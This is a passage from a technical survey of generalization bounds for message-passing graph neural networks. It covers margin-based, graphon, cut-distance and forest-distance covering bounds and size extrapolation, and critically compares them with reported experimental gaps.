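| PROTEINS | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
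| MUTAG | −4.8 | −4.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| SIDER | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| BACE | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The bound and the generalization gap are both largest on ENZYMES, the gap by far. The bound is also much smaller than the class counts of 51 to 1,309 that Li and colleagues list for comparison. They conclude that the bound closely mirrors the measured gaps. The evidence for how the bound responds to depth is weaker. As depth changes, the bound and the gap move in opposite directions on ENZYMES and BACE, and on all five datasets the change in the gap is within the variation between training runs.

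Even the values below 1 are not useful guarantees, because the paper sets $\gamma=1$ and measures margins between softmax probabilities. These margins are always below 1, so every training graph counts as an error.

The two factors in the bound, the scatter within classes and $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$, are more informative when Li and colleagues add counts of cycles with three to six nodes. On ENZYMES, both factors rose slightly and the gap widened. On PROTEINS, the scatter fell slightly, $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ fell sharply, and the gap narrowed. Franks and colleagues found that cycle marks widened the gap on PROTEINS, but they used linear classifiers and no node features. Whether a distinction helps therefore seems to depend on what other node information the model receives.

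Rescaling the final graph vectors, which limits $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$, reduced the gap for one-layer networks on ENZYMES from 25 to 15 points. The published tables list only gaps, so they do not show whether test accuracy improved.

### Labels that follow a distance

Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, explicitly assume a relation between graph structure and labels. They use the Tree Mover's Distance, which compares two graphs by how closely their computation trees can be matched. For a more expressive architecture, they first rewrite each graph so that an ordinary MPNN can use the extra information, for example by adding cycle counts to the node features, and then measure the distance between the rewritten graphs. Each such architecture therefore has its own distance, and its outputs on two graphs differ by at most a constant times that distance.

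The assumption is that the probability of each label also changes gradually with one of these distances. Graphs that are close together then usually share a label. The training and test graphs are fixed, and only their labels are random. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph. In simplified form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}}(f)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\frac{M}{N^{2\alpha}\,\gamma^{1/k}\,\delta}+C\,\xi\right)$$

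for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/4. Here $M$ grows with the weights, the width and the maximum degree, $k$ is the number of weight matrices, and $C$ is a constant that limits, among other things, how fast the label probabilities change. More training graphs reduce the last term only if they lie closer to the test graphs.

Suppose the labels follow the distance based on a set $\mathcal{A}$ of patterns. The bound for a network that counts some or all of these patterns, and no others, contains the distance $\xi_{\mathcal{A}}$. Counting additional patterns either increases $\xi$ or leaves it unchanged, because extra features never bring graphs closer together. A network that counts too few patterns has a higher training error if it cannot fit the labels. Maskey and colleagues conclude that the best network is exactly as expressive as the task requires.

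However, the theorem compares only upper bounds, which Maskey and colleagues call qualitative guidelines. These bounds are vacuous, with values around $10^4$, though the earlier PAC-Bayes bound of Liao and colleagues is much larger, at about $10^{16}$.

The experiments tested the idea on random graphs labeled by whether the number of 3-cycles and 4-cycles is above the median. The table lists the architectures in order of expressive power, and all of them reached at least 99 percent training accuracy.

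| Architecture | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| MPNN | 84.9% |
| MPNN with 3-cycle counts | 86.6% |
| MPNN with counts of 3- and 4-cycles | 97.9% |
| MPNN with counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph GNN | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local Folklore 2-GNN | 84.5% |

Performance peaks where the theory predicts, but excess expressive power explains only part of the decline after the peak. Adding three irrelevant cycle lengths lowers performance by 1.3 points, while the last three architectures lose more than 11. The best network receives the relevant cycle counts as input, whereas these three receive none and have to learn from the labels which structures matter. The experiment therefore gives stronger support for supplying the right features than for limiting expressive power.

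Maskey and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels in three molecule datasets with random ones. Test error rose sharply on all three, although the training loss still converged to zero on Mutagenicity, the example they plot. The graphs and the architecture stayed the same, so no measure that ignores the labels can explain the change. With the original labels, accuracy was lower on test graphs further from the training set, which is consistent with the term $C\xi$.

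### What can be known before training

A common objection to explanations based on margins and clusters is that both are properties of a trained network. A margin can help certify that network using only the training graphs, but it does not help in choosing an architecture before training. Once the network is trained, a held-out set gives a more accurate estimate of generalization.

The objection applies to the three theories to different degrees. For the linear classifiers of Franks and colleagues, the colour counts are fixed, so finding the margin takes only the labels and a quick fit, with no neural network. For an MPNN, the margin depends on the learned weights. In the bound of Li and colleagues, the scatter within classes is computed from untrained colour histograms, and only $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ and the margins require the trained network. Maskey and colleagues can compute the distance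 between training and test graphs in advance, but they acknowledge that it is often unknown which distance the labels follow.

A method from August 2026 scores the alignment between structure and labels before training any GNN. Cucumides and Geerts (2026), in *AutoGrable*, address data tables, where someone must first decide how to turn the table into a graph. Each row becomes a node, and rows that share a value in a selected column are linked through a common node for that value. Ignoring the other columns, colour refinement then sorts the rows into groups with equal values in all selected columns. If group $j$ contains $N_j$ of the $N$ training rows, the score for a choice of columns is

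$$\text{held-out loss of a simple predictor}+\mu\cdot\frac1N\sum_j\sqrt{N_j}.$$

The simple predictor uses the label frequencies within each group, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum penalizes small groups. For 1,000 rows, it is 0.1 with ten equal groups and 1 if every row has its own group, as when rows are grouped by customer number. The same sum appears in the Rademacher bound of Carrasco and colleagues, with 1-WL classes in place of groups of rows. The first term measures whether the groups agree with the labels, which class counts do not.

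The penalty comes from a theorem about two-class problems. If the columns are chosen independently of the training rows, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error of a majority vote within each group exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

$$\text{(excess error of the best rule that is constant on groups)}+\frac1N\sum_j\sqrt{N_j}+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Finer groups can lower the first term but raise the second. Cucumides and Geerts report that, in controlled tasks, their method recovers the columns that determine the label. They also report that its graphs lead to better predictions on real tasks than graphs built by other methods. The method can also build no graph when none helps.

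The theorem covers the majority vote, not the GNN trained afterwards. That GNN also receives the unselected columns, so it can distinguish rows within a group. The score uses held-out labels, so it is a form of validation that takes little compute, not a prediction from structure alone.

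## Bounds from distances between graphs, 2022–2026

Colour refinement determines only whether an MPNN can distinguish two graphs, not how similar they are. Two molecules that differ in a single atom belong to different 1-WL classes, just as a molecule and a social network do. A theory that counts classes therefore cannot use the label of one molecule as evidence about the other. With a distance between graphs, each training graph also provides evidence about nearby graphs, because a network with moderate weights must give them similar outputs.

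### From a distance to a bound

The argument uses a property of learning algorithms that Huan Xu and Shie Mannor introduced under the name robustness. Divide the space of all labelled graphs into $K$ cells. An algorithm is $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust if the trained network's loss on a training graph always differs by less than $\varepsilon$ from its loss on any other labelled graph in the same cell. If no loss exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

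$$|R(f)-\hat R(f)|\le\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The bound follows from writing the expected loss as the average loss in each cell, weighted by the cell's probability. Replacing these probabilities with the cells' shares of the training sample changes the result by at most $M$ times the sum of the absolute differences. The Bretagnolle-Huber-Carol inequality bounds that sum by the square root above. Replacing each cell's average loss with the average over its training graphs then adds at most $\varepsilon$. The inequality depends only on the number of training graphs in each cell, so it still applies when the network's weights were chosen using the same sample.

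A distance supplies the cells. Cover the space of graphs with $K_\varepsilon$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$, where $K_\varepsilon$ is the covering number. Assign every graph to the nearest centre and split each group by label. Two graphs in the same cell are then at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the network and the loss together have Lipschitz constant $C$ with respect to the distance, the losses on the two graphs differ by at most $2C\varepsilon$. Two labels give $2K_\varepsilon$ cells, so

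$$|R(f)-\hat R(f)|\le2C\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{4K_\varepsilon\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Garg and colleagues also used a covering number, but they covered the space of weights. Here the balls cover the graphs, and the weights affect the bound only through $C$, so the number of parameters does not appear in it.

The table shows the trade-off between using few balls and keeping their radius small. It uses a hypothetical example with 10,000 training graphs, $C=M=1$ and 95 percent confidence, in which doubling the radius cuts the number of balls by a factor of ten.

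| Radius | Balls | First term | Square root | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

For some distances, theorists have proved only that MPNNs are equicontinuous. This means that for every tolerance there is a single threshold such that, if two graphs are closer than the threshold, every network in the class gives them outputs that differ by less than the tolerance. The recipe still works, with a function of the radius in place of $2C\varepsilon$. In either case, the difficulty is finding a distance that makes both terms small.

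### Graphs from a few graphons

The first results in this line made strong assumptions about the data. A graphon is a symmetric function $W(x,y)$ on the unit square, with values between 0 and 1, that can be used to generate random graphs. Each node gets a random number between 0 and 1, and two nodes with numbers $x$ and $y$ are joined with probability $W(x,y)$. A constant graphon gives every pair of nodes the same chance of an edge. A graphon that equals $p$ on two diagonal squares and $q$ elsewhere produces the two-class block model. A second function $f(x)$ can assign features to the nodes.

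In 2022, Sohir Maskey, Ron Levie and others assumed that every graph comes from one of a few graphons and that all graphs from the same graphon have the same label. Their graphs were dense and free of noise, and $W(x,y)$ was the weight of an edge, not its probability. *Generalization Bounds for Message Passing Networks on Mixture of Graphons* (Maskey, Kutyniok and Levie, 2024) added random edges and noise. It also multiplied the edge probabilities by $n^{-\alpha}$, so that larger graphs can be sparser.

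Let $\Gamma$ be the number of graphons, and $s$ the dimension of the space from which the nodes come, which is 1 for the unit interval. Without noise, and up to a term that shrinks exponentially with graph size, their theorem states

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_f\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{2^\Gamma}{N}\left[8\pi M^2+C\;\mathbb{E}_n\!\left[(1+\ln n)\,n^{2\alpha}\Big(n^{-\frac1{s+1}}+n^{-1}\Big)\right]\right].$$

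The supremum is over all networks that aggregate by a mean or by a sum divided by $n$ and stay within given Lipschitz limits. The constant $C$ grows with these limits and grows exponentially with depth.

The first term in the brackets comes from chance variation in how many training graphs each graphon contributes, and depends on neither the network nor the size of the graphs. The second comes from the differences between each random graph and its graphon. On a large graph, every network in the class gives nearly the same output as it would on the graphon itself, so it gives nearly the same output on all graphs from one graphon and cannot memorize them individually. For a single fixed network, the difference between its outputs on the graph and on the graphon would shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. A bound that holds for all networks in the class at once shrinks more slowly, as $n^{-1/(2(s+1))}$ up to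 a logarithmic factor.

Larger graphs thus tighten the bound. With $s=1$ and $\alpha=0$, increasing the graph size from 50 to 5,000 nodes reduces the second term by a factor of almost six. Maskey and colleagues expect this term to dominate, because $C$ is typically very large.

The number of graphons has to stay small, because each additional one doubles the bound. With ten graphons and $M=1$, the first term alone keeps the bound on the gap above 1 until there are about 26,000 training graphs. The graphs also have to be fairly dense, because the second term shrinks with $n$ only if $\alpha<1/(2s+2)$, which is 1/4 for the unit interval. The average degree must then grow faster than $n^{3/4}$, which is about 180 for 1,000 nodes. Molecular graphs don't meet this condition, because atoms have only a few bonds however large the molecule, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$.

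In the paper's experiments, each dataset contained 100,000 synthetic graphs with 50 nodes, half from a constant graphon and half from a wavy one. The bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than those of Garg and Liao, and it fell below 1 for networks with one layer. But 1 is still large for a cross-entropy loss, since assigning both labels equal probability gives a loss of 0.69. The task was also easy. In the densest dataset, the two kinds of graph have on average about 490 and 306 edges, with standard deviations below 20, so counting edges sorts them almost perfectly.

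### The cut distance

Levie (2023), in *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks*, made no assumption about where the graphs come from. Any graph with $n$ nodes can itself be written as a graphon. Divide the unit square into $n^2$ cells, one for each ordered pair of nodes, and let $W$ equal 1 on the cells of pairs that share an edge and 0 elsewhere. This puts graphs of all sizes into one space. The cut norm of the difference between two graphons is

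$$\|W-V\|_\square=\sup_{U,S\subset[0,1]}\left|\int_{U\times S}\big(W(x,y)-V(x,y)\big)\,dx\,dy\right|.$$

The cut norm compares how many edges the two graphs have between a set of nodes $U$ and a set $S$, and takes the largest difference over all choices of $U$ and $S$. The cut distance is the smallest cut norm over all rearrangements of the nodes of one graph. For graphs with features, the distance has a second term that compares the features under the same rearrangement.

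Random detail has little effect on the cut distance. In a large random graph with edge probability 1/2, edges join about half of the node pairs between any two large sets of nodes, so the graph is close to the constant graphon 1/2. Two such graphs are therefore also close to each other, even if no numbering of the nodes makes their edges agree.

Levie proved that MPNNs are Lipschitz with respect to the cut distance if they divide every sum of messages by $n$. The Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. To count the balls, he extended a version of Szemerédi's regularity lemma to graphs with features. By this lemma, a block model approximates any graph to within $\varepsilon$, and the number of blocks it needs depends on $\varepsilon$ but not on the graph. For every $c>1$ and all sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, the number of balls that cover all graphs is at most

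$$\kappa(\varepsilon)=2^{k^2},\qquad k=\big\lceil2^{2c/\varepsilon^2}\big\rceil.$$

With $c$ close to 1, a radius of 0.5 gives $k\approx2^8=256$ and about $2^{k^2}=2^{65{,}536}$ balls, a number with almost 20,000 digits. At a radius of 0.25, $k$ is about four billion and $k^2$ is about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

These figures illustrate how fast the formula grows, not how many balls are necessary, because the theorem covers only small radii. At radius 0.5, a single ball around the constant graphon 1/2 contains every graph without features. But at small radii, better counting could not remove the problem, because, as Levie notes, the covering number of this space grows faster than that of any finite-dimensional compact space.

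For two classes, Levie's bound on the generalization gap is a constant times the radius $\varepsilon$ that solves

$$\frac{\kappa(\varepsilon)^2\ln\kappa(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac N4.$$

This radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ln\ln N}$. Maskey and colleagues quote the rate without the square root, which would be faster but still extremely slow. Applied outside its proven range with $c=1$, the formula gives a radius of about 1.2 for the 134,000 molecules in QM9 and about 0.76 for $10^{80}$ training graphs, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The bound multiplies this radius by a constant that exceeds 4 at 95 percent confidence, even if the network and loss have Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound is above 3 in both cases.

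### One distance for approximation and generalization

The cut distance also separates some graphs that no MPNN can tell apart. The six-node cycle and the two triangles are a positive cut distance apart, because only one of the graphs contains triangles. Covering the space in this distance may therefore take more balls than an analysis of MPNNs needs. MPNNs also cannot have a universal approximation theorem for the functions that are continuous in the cut distance, since some of those functions take different values on these two graphs.

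Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2024), in *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs*, looked for a distance with three properties:

- MPNNs are Lipschitz with respect to it.
- For any two graphs at a positive distance, some MPNN gives different outputs.
- The space of graphs, together with its limits, is compact, so finitely many balls of any given radius cover it.

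These requirements conflict because compactness requires many graphs to be close together, but graphs on which MPNNs give very different outputs must be far apart. The Tree Mover's Distance, which Ching-Yao Chuang and Stefanie Jegelka introduced in 2022, has the first two properties but does not make the space of all graphs compact.

Rauchwerger and colleagues replace the colours of colour refinement with nested distributions called iterated degree measures. At level 0, a node has its feature vector. At level 1, it also has the distribution of its neighbours' features. In a graph with $n$ nodes, each neighbour has mass $1/n$, so the total mass is the node's degree divided by $n$. Each further level adds the distribution of what the neighbours had at the previous level. The same construction works for graphons, with integrals in place of sums.

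The distance between two nodes is the distance between their features plus the cost of transporting one node's distributions onto the other's. Any difference in total mass adds to this cost. The distance between two graphs is the cost of transporting all nodes of one graph onto those of the other.

Without features and with one level, the distance between the six-node cycle and the six-node path is $2/36\approx0.056$. Every node of the cycle has two neighbours and so a mass of 2/6. Four nodes of the path also have a mass of 2/6, but its two end nodes have a mass of 1/6, so matching the graphs requires moving two of the six nodes by 1/6 each. The distance between the cycle and the two triangles is 0 at every level.

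This distance has all three properties for MPNNs that divide sums by $n$. Two graphs are close in this distance if and only if every MPNN gives them close outputs. The Stone-Weierstrass theorem then shows that MPNNs can approximate every function that is continuous in this distance. Such a function must take the same value on the six-node cycle and the two triangles, so the theorem is consistent with the limit set by colour refinement.

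The generalization bound follows from the covering recipe and makes no assumption about the data distribution or the number of weights. But compactness guarantees only that the number of balls is finite. Vasileiou, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Covered Forest*, point out that the proof gives no concrete limit on this number. We therefore can't use the proof to calculate how many training graphs a given guarantee requires.

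### Fewer balls than classes

*Covered Forest* does count the balls, but only for graphs with a limited number of nodes. For graphs without features, it uses the tree distance, which Jan Böker defined in 2021. Two graphs with adjacency matrices $A$ and $B$ are isomorphic if $AP=PB$ for some permutation matrix $P$. The tree distance also allows doubly stochastic matrices, which have non-negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1:

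$$\delta(G,H)=\min_{S}\|AS-SB\|_\square.$$

The cut norm of a matrix is the largest absolute value of the sum of its entries over any choice of rows and columns, here without division by $n^2$. For the six-node cycle and the two triangles, we can set every entry of $S$ to 1/6. Every node has two neighbours, so all entries of $AS$ and $SB$ are 1/3, and the distance is 0. In general, the distance is 0 exactly when colour refinement cannot separate the graphs.

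Deleting an edge changes two entries of $A$, so it moves a graph by at most 2. It also always changes the 1-WL class, because colour refinement detects the number of edges. Several classes can therefore share a small ball. If $m$ is the number of 1-WL classes among graphs with $n$ nodes, Vasileiou and colleagues prove that $m/(k+1)$ balls of radius $4k$ are enough. The gap is then at most

$$C\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{8k}{n^2}\right)+M\sqrt{\frac{\frac{4m}{k+1}\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

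for every whole number $k\geq 1$. The function $\gamma$ limits how much the outputs of MPNNs can differ at a given tree distance, and $C$ contains the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the final layers. At radius 0, with one ball per class, the recipe largely recovers the earlier bound of Morris and colleagues. It also extends that bound to losses such as cross-entropy and absolute error.

The improvement over class counts is modest. There are up to 12 million 1-WL classes among graphs with ten nodes. With 12 million classes and $M=1$, the square root falls below 1 only with more than 33 million training graphs at radius 0, or about three million at radius 40. A radius of 40 is large, since no two graphs with ten nodes are more than 90 apart. A single ball of radius 92 contains all of them, but the formula still allows about 500,000 balls at that radius. Vasileiou and colleagues leave open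 whether a better count exists for general graphs. Their theorem also proves that $\gamma$ exists but gives no formula for it, so one cannot compute the first term.

Some narrower families have much smaller covers. One is the family of binary trees in which every node has either two children or none. For large trees, the number of balls of radius $8k$ in the cover is the number of trees divided by about $6.2^k$, so it falls exponentially with the radius instead of linearly.

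In another family, an extra edge attaches a path of $n$ nodes to a collection of separate paths with $n$ nodes in total. Deleting this edge leaves a graph that depends only on the lengths of the separate paths. Two graphs with the same lengths are therefore at most $2+2=4$ apart, wherever the extra edge attaches. For $n=10$ there are 42 ways to write 10 as a sum of lengths, so 42 balls of radius 4 cover at least 210 classes. The number of classes per ball grows at least as fast as $n/2$, so the advantage over counting classes increases with graph size.

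In their survey, Vasileiou and colleagues describe these covering bounds as much tighter than Levie's, which they expect because the space of graphs is far more restricted.

### Features and mean aggregation

For graphs with features, *Covered Forest* introduces the forest distance. The definition starts with the computation tree of every node, with $L$ levels below the root, and adds dummy nodes with feature 0 until every node above the last level has $n-1$ children, so that all trees have the same shape. The forest distance is the smallest total difference in features over all ways of matching the trees of one graph with those of the other, branch by branch.

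For example, suppose all nodes have the feature 1, and deleting an edge turns a six-node cycle into a path. With one level, two trees each lose one child, so the distance is 2. With two levels, the distance is 8, because the missing edge also removes nodes further down the trees.

Vasileiou and colleagues proved that the forest distance equals the Tree Mover's Distance. The Tree Mover's Distance, the older definition, leads to a faster algorithm, while the forest distance shows more directly which differences between two graphs contribute to the distance between them. An MPNN with sum aggregation and an averaging readout is Lipschitz in this distance, with a constant proportional to $1/n$. If no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, deleting an edge or changing one node's label produces a graph whose distance from the original is at most a constant that does not depend on $n$.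 The number of balls needed to cover the graphs then again falls by a factor of $k+1$ as the radius grows in proportion to $k$.

Averaging over neighbours requires a different distance, because the mean preserves only the proportions of the neighbours' colours. An earlier, normalized version of the Tree Mover's Distance still separates nodes whose neighbours have the same colour proportions but differ in number. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore define a variant of colour refinement that records only these proportions, and remove the surplus copies of branches from the computation trees. The resulting mean-forest distance between two graphs is 0 exactly when this variant cannot separate them, and it gives a bound of the same form. The number of classes in this bound never exceeds the number of 1-WL classes, because the variant separates only graphs that colour refinement also separates.

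### Computed bounds and measured gaps

Vasileiou and colleagues trained three-layer GINs on four molecular datasets. The table lists the losses, the absolute gap with its standard deviation over five training runs, and the reported values of the bound based on the forest distance.

| Dataset | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Bound, best radius | Bound, radius 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1.890 | 1.546 | 0.344 ± 0.095 | 0.705 | 0.946 |
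| NCI1 | 0.535 | 0.588 | 0.053 ± 0.151 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| MCF-7H | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.002 ± 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.007 ± 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

All the reported bounds at the best radius are within a factor of four of the gap, and the paper calls them tight. No earlier bound for MPNNs was nearly this close on real data.

However, the published formula does not appear to give these values. At radius 0, the bound is at least $M\sqrt{4m\ln2/N}$. NCI1 has 4,110 molecules, and Morris and colleagues counted 4,039 classes among them after three rounds of refinement. This makes the bound at least $1.65M$, which is vacuous because no loss exceeds $M$. $M$ is at least the average test loss, 0.588, so the bound is at least 0.97, about 12 times the reported 0.079. The formula could give 0.079 only if NCI1 had fewer than 27 classes.

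Kenji Kawaguchi and others refined the robustness theorem by replacing $K$ with the number of cells that contain training graphs, times a logarithm of $K$. This does not help at radius 0 either, because almost every molecule in NCI1 has a cell to itself.

The values at the best radius depend on a Lipschitz constant that Vasileiou and colleagues estimated from the outputs of randomly initialized networks. Training can increase this constant, so the result would be an estimate rather than a guarantee even with the correct number of balls.

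The measured gaps are also a weak test of whether the bound follows the true gap. On three of the datasets, the gap is smaller than its variation between runs. On MUTAG it is larger, but the test loss is lower than the training loss.

For pairs of graphs from each dataset, the forest distance correlated strongly with the difference between the outputs of untrained GINs at several depths. This supports the distance as a measure of how similar two graphs are for an MPNN, even though the bound built on it remains too large for these datasets.

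### Sparse and dense graphs of all sizes

The forest distance requires a limit on the number of nodes, and the distances of Levie and Rauchwerger suit only dense graphs. Amran, Gilat and Levie (2026), in *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs*, trace the restriction to dense graphs to the division by $n$. A document in Cora has about four neighbours among 2,708 documents, so dividing the sum of their features by 2,708 shrinks the message to only 0.0015 times their average. An ordinary sum avoids this problem but grows without limit as dense graphs get larger.

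Their approach represents a graph as the operation of multiplying by its adjacency matrix, which replaces each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. A graphop, a concept from the limit theory of sparse graphs, generalizes this operation to infinitely many nodes. It is a symmetric linear operator on functions of the nodes that keeps non-negative functions non-negative. Unlike a graphon, it can describe an infinite graph in which every node has only a few neighbours.

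Amran and colleagues use what they call bounded fibre operators (bofops), the graphops that can increase a function's largest absolute value by at most a finite factor. For a finite graph, this factor is the largest row sum of the matrix. It equals the maximum degree for an ordinary sum and is at most 1 for a sum divided by $n$, so the same theory covers both kinds of aggregation.

Compactness requires a single bound on this factor for all graphs. With ordinary sums, graphs can therefore have any number of nodes, but their degrees must be bounded. The paper also proposes normalizing by degree as in a GCN, but without self-loops, which suits both sparse and dense graphs. Large hubs can still be a problem, since a star with 100 leaves has a factor of 10 under this normalization.

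The proof uses two distances. The first, the action metric, compares how two operators transform functions on their nodes, and MPNNs are Lipschitz with respect to it. The second extends the iterated degree measures of Rauchwerger and colleagues from graphons to bofops. MPNNs are equicontinuous with respect to it and separate any two graphs that are a positive distance apart. The space is compact under both distances, and every bofop is a limit of finite graphs.

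Universal approximation and generalization then follow as before, now for sparse and dense graphs together. For MPNNs with a common bound on their Lipschitz constants, the generalization gap tends to zero as the number of training graphs grows. Compactness and equicontinuity alone do not give a usable rate. They guarantee that some radius keeps the outputs within a given tolerance and that finitely many balls of that radius cover the space, but they determine neither the radius nor the number of balls. Extending the space also cannot make the rate faster, because any cover of the larger space must also cover the dense graphs.

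## Test graphs larger than the training graphs, 2021–2026

Labelling a large graph can mean solving a hard optimization problem, so practitioners often train a network on small graphs and use it on larger ones. The bounds for independent samples do not cover this case, because they assume that training and test graphs come from one distribution. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of the small training graphs and $P_2$ that of the large test graphs. The expected error on the large graphs is

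$$R_{P_2}(f)=\hat R(f)+\big(R_{P_1}(f)-\hat R(f)\big)+\big(R_{P_2}(f)-R_{P_1}(f)\big).$$

The earlier bounds limit the first difference, which is the usual generalization gap. The second compares two distributions, and it can stay large no matter how many small graphs the sample contains. Bounds based on graph limits allow graphs of any size, but they also assume the same mix of sizes in training and testing.

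Le and Weber (2026) point out in *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* that learning on small graphs and predicting on large ones also differs from transferring a fixed network across sizes. Transfer results bound how much a fixed network's output changes as the input graph grows. A network that returns 0 for every graph transfers perfectly but predicts nothing, while one that counts edges gives the correct count at every size even though its output grows with the graph.

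### Unseen neighbourhoods

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that a network that fits small graphs perfectly can still fail on large ones if the neighbourhoods of nodes change with graph size. They describe a node's neighbourhood by its $d$-pattern, the node's colour after $d$ rounds of colour refinement. Without node features, the 1-pattern is the node's degree.

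Counting edges shows the problem. One layer computes each node's degree, and the readout adds the degrees and halves the sum. Suppose that no node in the training graphs has more than three neighbours. Then the network

$$\frac12\sum_{v}\big[\deg(v)+c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\deg(v)-3)\big]$$

is exact on every training graph, whatever the value of $c$. On a star with 100 leaves, it returns $100+48.5c$ instead of 100. The training data contain no information about $c$.

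The general theorem covers any graph-level task that a network of depth $d$ solves at all sizes. If every large graph has a node with a $d$-pattern that never occurs in the small graphs, then another network, at most three layers deeper, is exact on all small graphs and has an arbitrarily large error on every large one. Yehudai and colleagues build this network to match the first one on the known patterns and to write a 1 into an extra coordinate at nodes with new patterns. The last layer multiplies this coordinate by a large number. For node-level tasks, the harmful patterns can also occur in training, provided they are rare. If they make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the nodes in small graphs but a share $\Delta$ in large ones, some network has error below $\varepsilon$ on the small graphs and $\Delta$ on the large ones.

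These theorems show that bad networks exist, but not that training finds them. For a single linear layer trained to count edges, we can work out which solution training finds. With weight $w_1$ for the node itself, $w_2$ for its neighbours and bias $b$, the layer predicts $n(w_1+b)+2mw_2$ edges for a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges. This is correct for all graphs only if $w_1+b=0$ and $w_2=1/2$. But if all training graphs are cycles, then $m=n$, and every solution of $w_1+b+2w_2=1$ fits them perfectly. Gradient descent with small steps converges to the solution nearest its starting point. Starting from zero, it reaches $w_1=b=1/6$ and $w_2=1/3$.

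| Test graph | Edges | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle with 1,000 nodes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 nodes, each with 4 neighbours | 200 | 167 |
| Complete graph with 100 nodes | 4,950 | 3,333 |

Larger cycles cause no error, so the failure comes from the change in degree, not size itself. Adding training graphs with a different ratio of nodes to edges would determine the right weights. Penalizing squared weights would not, because the solution that gradient descent found already has the smallest sum of squares. Penalizing the absolute values of the weights selects the correct solution whenever $2m>n$, which holds for cycles, so the analysis by Yehudai and colleagues contains an exception to their conclusion that simple regularization does not help.

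In experiments with nonlinear networks, a network with random weights supplied the labels, so a solution for all graph sizes existed. A second, wider network, trained on random graphs with 40 to 50 nodes and edge probability $p=0.3$, predicted the labels of held-out small graphs almost perfectly. Its error rose as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes, where a node has about 45 neighbours instead of about 14. Lowering $p$ in the test graphs to keep the average degree constant greatly improved the network's performance on large graphs. On test graphs with 100 nodes, the error was lowest at $p=0.15$, which gives about the same degree as in training.

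They also divided seven real datasets by size, training on the smallest half of the graphs and testing on the largest tenth. The pattern distance in the table is the total variation distance between the $d$-patterns of small and large graphs, which is 1 if they have none in common. The accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Pattern distance | Small graphs | Large graphs | Large graphs, with pretraining |
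|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1 | 56.5 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
| Twitch | 1 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 |
| PROTEINS | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 84.7 |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 74.8 |
| D&D | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 74.9 |

Accuracy was lower on large graphs in five of the seven datasets, but the pattern distance is a poor predictor of the drop. Accuracy fell by almost 10 points on NCI1, where the distance was 0.16, but did not fall on PROTEINS, where it was 0.48. On Deezer, the network did worse than random guessing between two classes, so in large graphs the labels probably also relate differently to structure or occur in different proportions.

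The pretraining in the last column teaches the network to predict how often each feature occurs at each level of a node's computation tree. This task needs no labels, so the pretraining can include the large graphs. Pretraining raised average accuracy from 63.5 to 67.5 percent, though results varied by up to 12 points between runs, and it did not solve edge counting.

### Matching the steps of an algorithm

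Some networks do predict well on much larger graphs, for example when they learn to compute shortest paths. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, explain this by how MLPs behave outside their training range. They proved that an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, trained by gradient descent, quickly becomes linear along every ray from the origin. An MLP trained on $x^2$ between −1 and 1 therefore continues as a straight line beyond that range. An MLP trained on a linear function extrapolates it correctly if the training inputs cover all directions. In the edge-counting example, a training set of cycles fails a similar condition because every cycle has the same ratio of nodes to edges.

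The Bellman-Ford algorithm computes shortest paths by repeating the step

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v\in\mathcal N(u)}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance from the source to $u$ within $k$ steps and $w(v,u)$ is the length of an edge. If one neighbour is at distance 3 along an edge of length 4, and another at distance 5 along an edge of length 1, the new distance is $\min(7,6)=6$. In an MPNN that aggregates by a minimum, the MLP only has to learn to add two numbers, which is a linear function. With sum aggregation, the MLPs must also recover a minimum from a sum. This takes strongly nonlinear functions, such as exponentials, which an MLP can approximate within its training range but not far outside it.

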